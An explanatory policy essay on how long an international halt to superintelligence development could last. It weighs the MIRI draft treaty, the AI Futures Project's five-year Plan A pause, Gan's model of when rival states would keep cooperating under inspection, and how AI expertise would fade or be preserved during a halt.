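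Progress would probably slow if nobody could train large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers switched from an older network design to the transformer, and learned to balance model size against the amount of training data. Both changes saved more computation in larger training runs. The roughly fourfold annual growth in computing budgets may therefore explain much of what looks like steady progress from new ideas.

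If only the other 12 per cent of progress continued, the yearly factor would drop from 3 to about 1.14, and the 16 chips would need about 45 years. That is an extreme reading, because somebody had to invent the transformer, and a researcher with a few chips might find the next idea of that kind. The study also covers only the main training run, not gains from post-training. But it suggests that a limit on computing power would slow research even if governments allowed the research to continue.

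No ban on research would work perfectly, so some progress would continue. If a ban cut the yearly factor to 1.3, it would take about 23 years before the 16 chips could train today's largest models. To delay that for 30 years, governments would have to hold the factor to about 1.22. On these figures, a halt could last decades, but only if the research ban were very effective.

### Decades or a five-year pause

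Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt that lasts decades. They expect making superintelligence safe to be hard, and being confident that somebody has succeeded to be harder still. They say a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but countries would review it every three years. They would lift the restrictions once several conditions were met, including that safety researchers had built up a record of solving such problems over several years.

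The draft treaty may not last as long as necessary. A country outside it might build superintelligence, or a member might do so secretly. If leaders feared a secret project enough, they might abandon the treaty and start their own. To discourage withdrawal, the draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before it leaves, and to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

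*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, describes a shorter pause. The group calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries make their agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, the expert-level models would help researchers make superintelligence safe.

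According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but cannot prevent it. Plan A aims only at delay, so Barnett and colleagues' argument that restraint only delays a technology is not an objection to the plan.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* why the pause is not longer. One reason is that treaties break down. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine ended them, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another reason is that chips and methods keep improving, so people would eventually be able to train dangerous models on the sort of equipment a university owns.

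The third reason is hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence with the remaining 1.5 per cent. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and 1.5 per cent of that is about 13,000, enough to do 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. A secret project of that size could quickly match today's largest training runs, so the estimate of more than a decade depends on superintelligence being well beyond what such runs can produce.

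The AI Futures Project also considers a full stop, which it calls Plan S. It doubts that even a well-run stop would last more than a decade or so before another race began. But the group is not certain, and a team member wrote in the discussion under its announcement that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

The history of treaties partly supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles indefinitely, and the United States withdrew 32 years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. So a decade looks pessimistic for a treaty that the great powers want to keep. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty collapsing. Scher and colleagues think a single country building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, and by that standard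 the treaty would have failed several times.

A small yearly risk also adds up. If a halt had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. Nobody knows the real yearly risk, but it would have to be very low for a plan that needs a thirty-year halt to work.

If Plan A collapsed, countries would already have expert-level AI and many more data centres, so a new race would be faster and more dangerous, as the plan's supporters accept. They propose putting each country's data centres where its rival could seize them, which would give the owner a reason to destroy them if the deal collapsed. If a full stop collapsed, the race would begin from weaker models, but a small secret project would matter more because nobody else would have advanced.

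One participant in the online discussion suggested another way to delay AGI, by severely restricting the supply of chips while letting research continue. The participant thought this could often add 15 to 30 years. It could not if the computation a model needs kept falling threefold each year, because the total drop over 15 years would be 14-million-fold. The suggestion makes sense only if a shortage of chips slows research dramatically. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes that more plausible but does not prove it.

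### How long rivals would choose to cooperate

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two rivals would choose to keep a pause if each could cheat. Gan imagines a leading country, where AI has already automated machine-learning engineering, and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research, while their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

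If the follower starts a secret programme on the first day of the pause, it catches up with the leader in 12 months. It takes more than six months because most of its earlier progress, 81 per cent in the main example, came from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it closes the gap. A programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster, in 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader therefore has less time to discover a later programme and respond, even though the visible lead has not changed.

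Gan assigns a country a value of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors uncover cheating an average of *m* times a month, their chance of catching it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32 per cent chance of detection is just enough to deter the follower, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying.

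As the response time shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive to keep the chance at 32 per cent, so they cost more. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, the difference in payoff between cooperating and racing. In the main example, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.89 months.

Changing one assumption at a time moves this date a great deal:

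| Assumption | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cooperation never starts |
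| The leader would gain 55 per cent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. When Gan uses the higher catastrophe risks from the takeoff scenario behind the model, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though the leader in the main example would still reach the final level of capability first. A country that cheated despite the deterrent would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so governments that could not tolerate one success would need far more inspections.

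The deadline exists because computing power keeps growing during the pause, which shortens the response time. If governments froze computing power, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months, and this particular deadline would disappear. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China limit the number of AI chips made each year. Plan A relies on a five-year pause while computing power grows rapidly, so it would need much cheaper inspections than Gan's main example, or some other way to make cooperation more attractive.

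### What forgetting would add

Forgetting would slow a restart most if a halt stopped all practice, but the MIRI draft would allow some to continue. At half their full speed, about 770 H100s would take a month to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 77,000 H100s the same time. Engineers could therefore keep practicing on hundreds of chips but not on tens of thousands. Any skills they lost would be those needed to run very large projects, which companies have published least about.

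The papers, public code and downloaded models would survive, as would the chips unless governments decommissioned them. If the treaty failed, a government would mainly have to relearn how to train at large scale. Nobody has measured how long that would take. Open developers who are in practice trail the leading companies by less than a year, and relearning how to make Fogbank probably took two or three. Those cases suggest a delay of one to three years for a rich government, though neither closely resembles a large AI project. A group that had less money or had to work secretly could take longer.

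A delay of that length would be useful if every country had to start from the same position, because other governments might notice the new programme and stop it or revive the agreement. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped inspectors would do much the same with nuclear weapons. But a country that had cheated throughout the halt would still have skills that the countries that obeyed had lost.

In Gan's model, the time available to respond is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If both countries had lost the same skills, a secret programme might take three months longer and so might the leader's response, leaving the result unchanged. If only the leader had lost them, cheating would become more attractive. On the first day of the pause in the main example, cooperation becomes impossible if the leader is delayed by more than about five months.

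Human forgetting would also slow the programmes in Gan's model less than it would slow programmes after a halt that began with today's technology. AI does much of the research in the model, and saved weights do not lose skill through lack of practice. The longer governments wait before halting development, the more capable the models that could help someone restart it.

### Losing the ability to inspect and to make AI safe

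The expertise that lets people build AI also lets them recognise when others are building it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would read training code to decide whether it used an unapproved method. Other officials would test finished models to see whether methods were improving despite the ban, then adjust the limits. An inspector who had never trained a large model might miss a disguised improvement, or mistake harmless code for a violation and provoke a crisis.

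The first inspectors could come from today's AI companies. Their successors would be harder to train, because the draft forbids countries from teaching prohibited research. Scher and colleagues recommend investing in verification expertise now. A treaty that lasted decades would also need a way to teach inspectors about methods everyone else was forbidden to learn.

Without that teaching, officials might keep the rules but forget the reasons for them. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP makes sense only for the methods of 2025, and with a much better method, somebody could build a dangerous model within it. The British navy made a similar mistake when it kept issuing juice to prevent scurvy but switched from lemons to limes, which contain less vitamin C.

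Safety research depends on many of the same skills. Researchers learn how models fail partly by training them, changing them and testing the results. If that expertise faded during a long halt, researchers might not develop the safety methods that were supposed to allow the halt to end. The draft tries to avoid this by allowing special permission for safety evaluations and other activities that officials consider safe. But more practice would also leave more safety researchers able to build a forbidden model.

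### Preserving, restricting or losing the expertise

Governments could preserve expertise by keeping researchers at work and making their methods public. Under Plan A, which takes this approach, companies would have to publish their algorithms but not the weights of their best models, and governments would try to limit progress in methods. Many people could then check for danger, and countries would be ready to respond if someone cheated. But people working on a secret project could use the same publications.

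One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict knowledge instead. Only researchers with security clearances would learn advanced methods, and American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories. The commenter argued that most AI breakthroughs had depended on people giving ideas away, as Google did with the transformer, so stopping such sharing would slow the field drastically.

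Another participant replied that if these laboratories found an extremely efficient method, both governments would know it and could use it secretly, so the agreement might not survive. A member of the AI Futures Project team added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. These objections are weaker if the laboratories stop looking for better methods and their cleared staff only inspect, test existing models and keep old skills alive, as the American weapons laboratories have tried to do since nuclear testing stopped. Even then, the staff might make discoveries by accident, and the MIRI draft provides for secure reporting of those.

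The commenter preferred a stricter policy, under which governments would close the laboratories and forbid anyone to fund AI research or train new researchers. This would do the most to stop progress in methods, and over two generations it could also leave few people with experience of training large models.

For the first few decades, though, a halt would leave many experts alive and out of work, and a secret project could hire them. China's EUV project shows how much a few veterans can contribute. The MIRI draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent for dealing with this. Paying AI researchers to work on something else would make them easier to track, and if the new work were far enough from AI, their old skills would still fade.

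Whether governments should preserve AI expertise or let it fade depends on how long the halt is meant to last. Few experts would retire during a five-year pause, so governments would gain little from letting expertise fade and could lose the people they needed for safety research and inspections. In a halt of thirty years or more, skills would fade unless governments paid to maintain them. They could let most engineers move to other work while a small international group kept practising on models below the legal limit and trained its own successors. That group could recognise violations and advise on a safe restart, but its members would also be the people best able to help a country cheat.
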